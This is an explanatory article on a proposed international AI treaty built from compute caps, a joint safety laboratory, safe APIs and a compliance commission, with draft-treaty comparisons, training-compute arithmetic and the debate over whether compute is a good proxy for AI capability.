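# A four-part international AI treaty: compute caps, a joint safety laboratory, limited API access and a compliance commission

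## What does the four-part treaty proposal say, and where did it come from?

The four-part AI treaty is a proposed international agreement to limit how capable an AI system anyone may build and to share the work of making such systems safe. It comes from an open letter that Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster, and a small team released at the end of October 2023. Under the treaty, states would cap the computation used to train any one AI model and lower the cap over time. They would also run a joint safety laboratory, open up access to models of limited ability, and appoint a commission to check compliance. No government has adopted the plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to enforce such rules, places international proposals of this type "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

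### The open letter of October 2023

The team timed the letter for the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. Bilge was then a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen and a "superforecaster", a label for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other team members worked in forecasting, data science, cybersecurity and AI risk management. They announced the letter on 30 October in a press release, PRNewswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023).

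In the letter the signatories called on governments to respond to catastrophic risks from misuse of AI, from its wider effects on society, and from loss of human control over it. The treaty's central aim was to prevent "the unchecked escalation of the capabilities of AI systems" while keeping their benefits. They suggested four core components:

- Global compute thresholds: thresholds, upheld internationally, on the computation used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve.
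- A "CERN for AI Safety": a collaborative laboratory on the pattern of the European particle-physics centre near Geneva, where countries would pool resources and expertise for safety research and for developing AI safely.
- Safe APIs: remote access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, so as to weaken the incentive to race.
- A compliance commission: an international body responsible for monitoring whether the treaty's members comply.

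The press release lists three of these components and leaves out the safe APIs. Its wording ("several core components, including") allows for a fourth, so the omission is weak evidence of any change of mind. However, the release still includes "the benefits of AI for all" among the treaty's aims without mentioning the one component that would have delivered benefits directly.

The signatories were better known than the organisers. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council; the physicist Max Tegmark; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said he had wanted a CERN for AI since 2017. Two held positions at companies that the treaty would restrain. Victoria Krakovna was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on the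 board of Anthropic. Geoffrey Odlum, a former US diplomat who had worked on nuclear nonproliferation, called the treaty feasible and said only political will was missing. He cited the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as proof that states can agree on verifiable rules. But the biological weapons treaty has no inspection body and no agreed means of verification.

### From the letter to draft treaties

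The letter's signatories also asked the summit to set up a working group, with broad international support, to write a blueprint for the treaty. Governments did not do so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes what they did instead: further summits in South Korea and France, AI safety institutes in several countries, and a scientific report with contributions from 33 countries. Many of the official initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Drafting an actual treaty was left to researchers and campaigners, some of whom had started before the letter came out.

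- The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 draft with Bilge as lead author, was a first attempt at a concrete blueprint, and would reserve the largest permitted training runs for a joint laboratory.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, posted about two weeks before the letter, proposed a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else.
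- Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted articles in November that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computation and have states review that amount at least once a year.
- *A Narrow Path*, a plan of 2024–25 by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) for 20 years.
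- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

Sources differ on who wrote the compute-cap treaty. Its first page lists only Miotti, while Scholefield and colleagues credit Miotti and Akash Wasil. A forum post, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, probably explains the difference, because its writer mentions having worked with Miotti on the draft.

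Miotti contributed to three of the five drafts and Bilge to two, and Miotti took some principles of the compute-cap treaty from TAISC. Miotti also founded ControlAI, a campaign group where Bilge was working as a policy researcher by 2025. The agreement among the first four drafts therefore comes mostly from one circle refining its idea, and should not count as four groups reaching it separately. The MIRI draft is more independent, and it differs from the letter on a major point. Scher and colleagues list a joint global development project among the alternatives to their own plan, and argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until someone has dealt with the catastrophic risks.

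Interest has since spread beyond that circle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, counting only those with detailed measures for verification or enforcement. The public campaign has also shifted its focus from computation to outcomes. In September 2025, more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed a petition for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). By June 2026, the main demand in Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) was a ban on superintelligence itself. Inspectors would still need something to measure under such a ban, and most of the detailed drafts use computation.

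### Training compute, and what "threshold" means

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers run a program that sets these numbers automatically. It feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Developers then refine it by training it further on examples, feedback and practice tasks.

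This process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. Nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal, or say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. Regulating an input is appealing partly because a regulator who cannot tell from the finished model whether it is dangerous can still measure the computation used to train it.

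The count is the training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb gives it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the steps above. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁴ at which both Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would ban training.

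FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run. One such chip would take about 500 years to train the model in the example, while 10,000 of them would take about 18 days. Because a cap applies to the total, a developer cannot get under it by using slower chips or training for longer.

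Hausenloy and colleagues give the standard reasons for choosing compute. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, cloud companies already track their use, and every AI method needs them. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers call this a scaling law, though it is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. But algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, keeps reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If new methods halve it, a model trained right at an unchanged cap will be as capable as one that would earlier have needed twice the cap, so the treaty's members would have to halve the cap to hold ability where it was. The letter therefore includes a procedure for lowering the thresholds.

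The word "threshold" in the letter could mean either a level of compute that triggers regulation or a ceiling that models may not exceed. In existing law it usually means a trigger. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models above a certain training compute as posing "systemic risk" and regulates them, but does not forbid them. The organisers' press release shows that they meant a ceiling, since it describes "limits on the amount of computation that can be used" to train a model.

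In a statement for the same release, Bengio, another signatory, said that companies designing systems beyond some level of computation should be "demonstrably safe", which sounds like a condition for going ahead rather than a ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, with rigorous oversight above a compute threshold and a power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Miotti's treaty has both a "Danger Threshold", above which states must regulate developers, and a much higher "Moratorium Threshold", above which states must stop them. It is clearest to call the prohibiting line a compute cap and the lower line, above which training may proceed only under supervision, a monitoring threshold.

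### What an API is, and whom a treaty binds

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. When a company offers a model through an API, the customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the company's machines, and only the answer comes back. Because the company keeps the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, it can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or cut a customer off. Miotti's treaty relies on this control when it gives withdrawal of API access as an example of stopping a dangerous model from spreading. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way, because anyone can download its weights and run it. The letter's safe APIs would also restrict the model itself, whose abilities would have to stay within limits estimated to be safe. The letter does not specify who would make the estimate.

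A treaty binds only the states that join it, which are called parties; the rest are non-parties. Signing usually signals an intention to join, and a state becomes legally bound once it has ratified the text, in many countries with its parliament's consent, and the treaty has entered into force. The treaty's rules apply to companies through national law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the institute's draft, describes a typical arrangement in which each signatory promises not to conduct training above the limit and not to permit it within its jurisdiction, so a government that let a private laboratory break the cap would itself be in breach. Parties can normally leave. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give twelve months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

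### Why the four parts belong together

The case for the treaty starts from competition. MIRI says that nobody gains from building superhuman machines that escape control, but AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. Miotti says companies are in the same position, and cites Ian Hogarth, then head of the UK government's AI taskforce, who describes firms that know their systems could be highly dangerous but cannot stop racing.

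Each developer has good reason to continue, because pausing while its rivals carry on would only delay the danger somewhat and lose the developer its place. The same holds between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This competition is the main reason for preferring a treaty to national rules. Scholefield and colleagues report two more: the harms would cross borders, and so does the supply chain for AI chips, which makes it hard for one country to verify compliance by itself.

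A cap changes companies' incentives because it holds them all to the same limit. They could still compete on price, products and efficiency, but none could get ahead by training ever larger models.

The compute cap does not itself make AI safe, so the proposal gives that job to the laboratory. Safe designs carry what Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". Research on them may be slow, while computing power and a direct connection to the internet make a system more capable and easier to sell, so less safe systems win under competition. With a cap in force, nobody could overtake the researchers working on safe designs. *Taking control* (2023), another paper in favour of the MAGIC laboratory, says explicitly that the global cap would let the laboratory do its research without being drawn into a race.

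The safe APIs give states something in return for accepting the compute cap. A country that accepts it forgoes the benefits of larger models, and a country with no AI industry may suspect that the leaders are using the cap to preserve their lead. Access to useful, limited models benefits both and removes one legitimate motive for building a rival system. It does little to deter a state that wants a capability nobody else has.

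The remaining part, the compliance commission, is meant to make the promises credible. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence was missing in September 2026, when ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

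How much a commission could do about this depends on what the states want. If each would prefer to stop as long as the others did too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Good monitoring may be enough to solve it, since a state that can see its rivals keeping the cap has no reason to break it. But a government might prefer to continue while its rivals stopped, because it expects to control what it builds and sees a decisive advantage in having it first. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which monitoring exposes cheating but deters it only if penalties follow. Scher and colleagues prepared for this harder case by including sanctions in their draft, with military force as a last resort. In the open letter, the commission only monitors, which would be enough if the leading states already wanted to stop and needed only proof that the others were complying.

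## What would a cap on training compute limit, and what would it miss?

The treaty's supporters worry about what a finished model can do. A cap on training compute addresses that worry only to the extent that training compute determines a model's abilities, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much it does.

### The case for capping compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap models' abilities directly. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and a test of the finished model could come too late. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Companies do this anyway, since a leading model can tie up tens of thousands of chips.

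The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws. Researchers measure a language model's error by a number called the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. When they train models at many scales, the loss falls along a regular curve, roughly

loss ≈ A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants fitted to the results. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further cut of that size costs ten times as much as the one before, so a developer held to a fixed C soon runs out of room to improve by this route.

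Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capabilities such as writing working code or planning a cyberattack, and capabilities with risk. All of these correlations are imprecise. Some abilities appear to improve suddenly as the loss falls, and a few get worse for a while. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk, but still better than anything else a regulator could measure so early.

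Compute has practical advantages too. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer might be able to adjust a test score, but using less compute with the same methods would make its model worse. Governments can also deny compute to others, a property that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls "excludable". They can restrict compute in a way they cannot restrict ideas because advanced chipmaking is so concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and US-led export controls already cover the chips and the machines for making them.

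However, Heim and Koessler defend a weaker measure than the treaty's cap. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they say it should generally not decide by itself which restrictions apply. If the filter flags a harmless model, the mistake does fairly little harm, because the developer does some extra tests and the regulator can then drop any unnecessary precautions. A cap's mistakes can't be corrected this way, because regulators can't examine a model that developers weren't allowed to train.

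Heim and Koessler add that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, but Miotti and MIRI would both ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU only adds duties. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million, so at the same prices a 10²⁴ run would cost about $700,000, which many start-ups could afford. A cap that low would largely fail to spare small developers, which is one of Heim and Koessler's arguments for using compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think setting the cap too high could be fatal, but they would let the treaty's technical body approve larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

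### The case against compute as a proxy

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of its evidence comes from small models that outperform larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data, training on instructions and other techniques that add little compute.

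This is weaker evidence against a compute cap than it looks, because Hooker compares models by number of parameters, while a cap would limit operations. Training a small model on a lot of text can take more compute than training a larger one on less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens that took 7.5 × 10²². The leaderboard does suggest that methods are improving quickly, which is a reason to lower a cap over time, but not necessarily to do without one.

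Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one has had safety training. A single threshold also doesn't suit every kind of model. Biological models need far less compute than language models, so the US government gave them a separate threshold of 10²³ operations in its 2023 executive order. At least one model has since exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but Hooker judges that it doesn't present a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Finally, no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number.

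As a remedy, Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a fixed percentile of newly released models, together with an index of other measures. That could work for regulators who want to examine the leading models, but not as a treaty cap, because the limit would rise whenever developers trained bigger models.

Later research partly supports Hooker. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's research centre, reports that the link between capability and pre-training compute has weakened. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text.) Heim co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper with the same title. The team still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but they would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. They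 advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because algorithmic progress makes that increasingly difficult. The treaty's cap is meant to hold capability at a fixed level, so this advice counts against the cap more than against the EU's law.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The paper relies on published research and reports no new measurements. The claim it rejects is also stronger than Heim and Koessler's, which was only that the two are correlated. The remaining disagreement is about how much capability a compute count can miss, which depends partly on which compute is counted.

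### What counts towards the total

The rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token covers only the tokens a model trains on. Post-training, which follows pre-training, includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and seldom more than 14%, and because measuring it all seemed impractical when so many downstream developers fine-tune models.

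A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended the opposite default, which is to count every operation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters unless a specific rule excludes it. By then, companies had released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. This makes it harder to separate training from ordinary use, because a model must generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and generating them takes the same kind of computation as ordinary use. It may generate many attempts for each one it learns from. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and self-play in their definition of a training run, but the definition doesn't specify whether every discarded attempt counts.

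The choice of rule can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic data, text that another AI model wrote. To get them, the company had an older model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, because there is no correction step, so this took a further

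2 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

Counting only the operations that directly update the new model gives a total of 8.4 × 10²³, which keeps the company within the treaty. Including the operations used to generate the synthetic data raises the total for the same model to 1.24 × 10²⁴, which puts the company in violation.

The European Commission uses both rules. It applies the narrow one to ordinary general-purpose models and the broad one, which includes discarded text, when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. But it exempts synthetic data that is open to the public, since it may be impossible to tell from other public text. Under that exemption, the company in the example could publish all 10 trillion tokens and bring its total back below the cap. The Commission also allows developers' estimates to be wrong by up to 30%. If the company reported 8.4 × 10²³, the true figure could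 be as high as about 1.09 × 10²⁴, so the company could not prove that it had kept to the cap even under the narrow rule. That margin is acceptable to a regulator when exceeding a threshold only triggers extra duties, but it would be too wide for a treaty commission that had to decide whether a state was in breach.

Developers can also start from a model that already exists:

- **Merging.** When a developer combines the weights of several models, the Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them. Hooker raises the harder case of separate models whose outputs a company combines only when they are in use. They can do much better together than any one of them, and it is unclear whether their training compute should be added together.
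- **Reuse.** Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer can save up to about ten times the compute by training a new model with the help of an old one. The Commission leaves out the older model's compute when the new one learns from its outputs, a method called distillation.
- **Expansion.** Enlarging a trained model instead of starting afresh saves 20–76%, by the same authors' estimate.
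- **Fine-tuning.** Under the EU's rules, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would allow over three times MIRI's entire cap.

A treaty could not copy the EU's one-third rule, because many powerful models would already exist when it began. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. They accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, but they would prohibit any further training run on them above 10²³ FLOP. This limit applies to each run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together, so a developer could stay under it by planning ten runs of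 9 × 10²² FLOP. As a safeguard, inspectors must approve every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse, so the outcome depends on their judgement as well as on the limit.

The draft by Scher and colleagues closes one smaller gap. Chips can run faster by using less precise numbers, and a developer might argue that two of these operations should count as one standard operation. Inspectors would count the operations both ways and use the higher figure.

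### What a model can gain after training

Running a trained model is called inference, and using more computation on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling, often improves the results. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and submit the best. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then 500 independent tries give it a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of at least one success. Developers can also build the model into an agent, a system that lets it use tools, store notes and work through a long task. None of this counts as training, because the model's parameters don't change.

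Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute developers can save by using more inference compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If those rates held, a model trained at a 10²⁴ cap could match one trained with 10²⁶, though it would need much more compute per answer. The estimates are rough, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Ansari also gives the example of 10²⁶ shrinking to 10²⁴, but in a summary of their paper, so it adds no independent support.

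*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes plateaus at which using more compute to run a model stops helping. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it, and getting past the plateau takes substantial research. On at least one test, though, performance kept rising across a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

If a model trained under the cap needs 100 times as much computation per answer, a given stock of chips produces a hundredth as many answers. A training cap would therefore restrict how widely people could use an ability, even where it failed to prevent all access to it. That would slow the spread of automation through an economy, but it would do little about a government that needed only one very good answer, such as a weapon design.

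A model needs some training to use the extra time well, but perhaps not much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites work in which a small amount of additional training led to significant gains, so a developer might be able to do this training within MIRI's limit for existing models.

The evidence suggests that post-training and inference contribute a large and growing part of a leading model's ability, but the companies that know how much have not published the figures. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, among the leading developers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. An older estimate is that improvements made after pre-training are worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker cites this estimate, as do Heim and Koessler on the other side of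 the argument, but both papers took it from the same 2023 study, which predates reasoning models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about four to one between inference and training computation, and predicts a further shift towards inference. That ratio also depends on the number of users, so it is a poor guide to ability.

One response would be to include inference in the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking it into account when calculating thresholds, while *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns of serious problems with this approach. A developer can add up the operations in a training run once it finishes, but inference has no such end point. Customers decide how much to use, and copies of an open-weight model run on machines the developer doesn't know about. A treaty could limit the computation spent on any one task, but inspectors would then have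 to know what each task was.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, or one that could automate much of AI research and so might find methods that made up for the limit on chips. Once either kind of model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. Their draft also restricts research into better training methods, but its definition of those methods leaves out techniques such as prompting that do not change a model's parameters. In 2025 they believed that the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but warned that inference scaling could undermine it if states delayed. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024),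 raised the possibility that agreements would one day need to focus on post-training or inference.

Ansari's paper gives some idea of how hard it would be to control use. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial operation. But for these ratings the paper assumes that the company cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty between rival powers must address.

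### Compute thresholds already in law

Governments have already written training compute into law, though for a different purpose from the treaty's.

| Instrument | Training compute | What crossing the line triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
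| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports, with most duties on large developers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same models as in California | Disclosures, published risk management documents, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

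All four are monitoring thresholds and prohibit nothing. The EU's threshold does not settle a model's classification, because the developer can contest it and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria. This use of compute is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. They also mention an early Chinese draft law, written by scholars, that includes training compute among its criteria for "critical AI", so negotiators from the leading AI powers would at least recognise the unit.

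The American state laws have become less dependent on compute. New York's legislature first used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million to define which models the law covered, then adopted California's definition by amendment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The heaviest duties now fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test suits laws about companies that sell products, but a treaty could not rely on it because military laboratories have no sales. The New York amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency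 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

These laws offer little experience of verifying compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them or detecting undisclosed runs. Some companies may not track exactly how much compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. A company has limited motive to understate its compute when crossing the threshold leads only to reports and evaluations. A cap would strengthen that motive because an accurate figure could end the project, and the company's own government might also prefer a false figure.

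## Where would the cap be set, and how fast would it have to fall?

The caps in the drafts range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, better methods would cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by that same factor within a few years. How fast the cap would have to fall is therefore probably more important than where it starts, and it is also more uncertain.

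### The numbers in the drafts

Two other proposals include a specific cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests 10²⁷ FLOP in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The figures below for *A Narrow Path* also come from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, and those for TAISC come from Scholefield and colleagues.

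| Draft | Lower line (FLOP) and what it triggers | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | 10²³: only the joint laboratory may train above it | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10²¹: developers must follow safety regulations | 10²⁴ |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10²²: inspectors must approve the run | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | None given | 10²⁵ |
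| *A Narrow Path* (2024–25) | 10²⁵: developers need a licence | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁵: developers must report their compute | 10²⁷ |

The figures are not strictly comparable because Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers as its standard. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Read literally, Miotti's definition would leave out most of that training, so negotiators would have to rewrite it.

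Aguirre's cap covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including the compute used to run the model, so it would limit some of the inference scaling that a cap on training alone misses. Aguirre also wants a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running models, roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 H100 chips. *A Narrow Path* sets its speed limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If that limit applies to training, a run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would restrict developers long before the cap did.

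### Which models would have been illegal

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works them out from details such as a model's size, the amount of training data, or an executive's remark about cost. Scher and colleagues quote the DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures below.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Caps it exceeds |
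|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, possibly 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (range 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶) | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, probably 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | All except 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | All except 10²⁷ |

A cap of 10²⁴ would have banned every model in the table, including two whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before any of the drafts, so Miotti's cap was already below the leading model when the treaty appeared. Miotti's text also forbids states to let anyone possess or use a system above the cap, so OpenAI would have had to switch GPT-4 off. But the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. Under TAISC, a company could not have trained any of the six models, because they are all above 10²³, the threshold above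 which only the joint laboratory may train models.

No known model has exceeded the 10²⁷ cap. A year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025, so either growth has slowed or somebody has done a larger run without disclosing it. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

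Some of the slowdown may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies have put a lot of compute into experiments on better training methods. It adds that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which are smaller. A cap of 10²⁷ would therefore not have restricted any known model, and models would have kept improving below it. A cap of 10²⁶ would have affected more companies each year. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

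### Why the drafts differ by a factor of a thousand

The drafts' dates explain part of the difference. Frontier models used perhaps 25 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023, and later drafts may have set higher caps to avoid outlawing everything on the market. Miotti's cap rose from 10²⁴ in 2023 to 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*, and Bilge's rose from 2.5 × 10²⁵ in TAISC to the same 10²⁷. But the date can't be the main reason, since the MIRI draft is the newest of the six and has one of the two lowest caps.

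The drafts also differ in what the cap is for. Aguirre uses it as a backstop against runaway development of superintelligence, and chose 10²⁷ because no system trained by then had used that much compute. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low. For such systems he relies on other rules, above all strict legal liability for developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. *A Narrow Path* similarly relies on licensing for systems between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. The MIRI team are much less confident that regulators could recognise a safe model, so they want the cap to stop dangerous ones from being built at all.

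MIRI gives the most detailed explanation of its number. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't help much, because they hold only while methods and data stay the same. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, when the sensible thing to do is brake. They also believe the leading models of 2025 may have been close to some dangerous abilities. By then, AI companies were saying they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons.

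The cap also has to allow for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, and by then a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be considerably better than one trained with the same compute in 2025. MIRI also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, so the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At full theoretical speed, they would take about a week to reach the 10²² monitoring threshold and 730 days to reach the cap.

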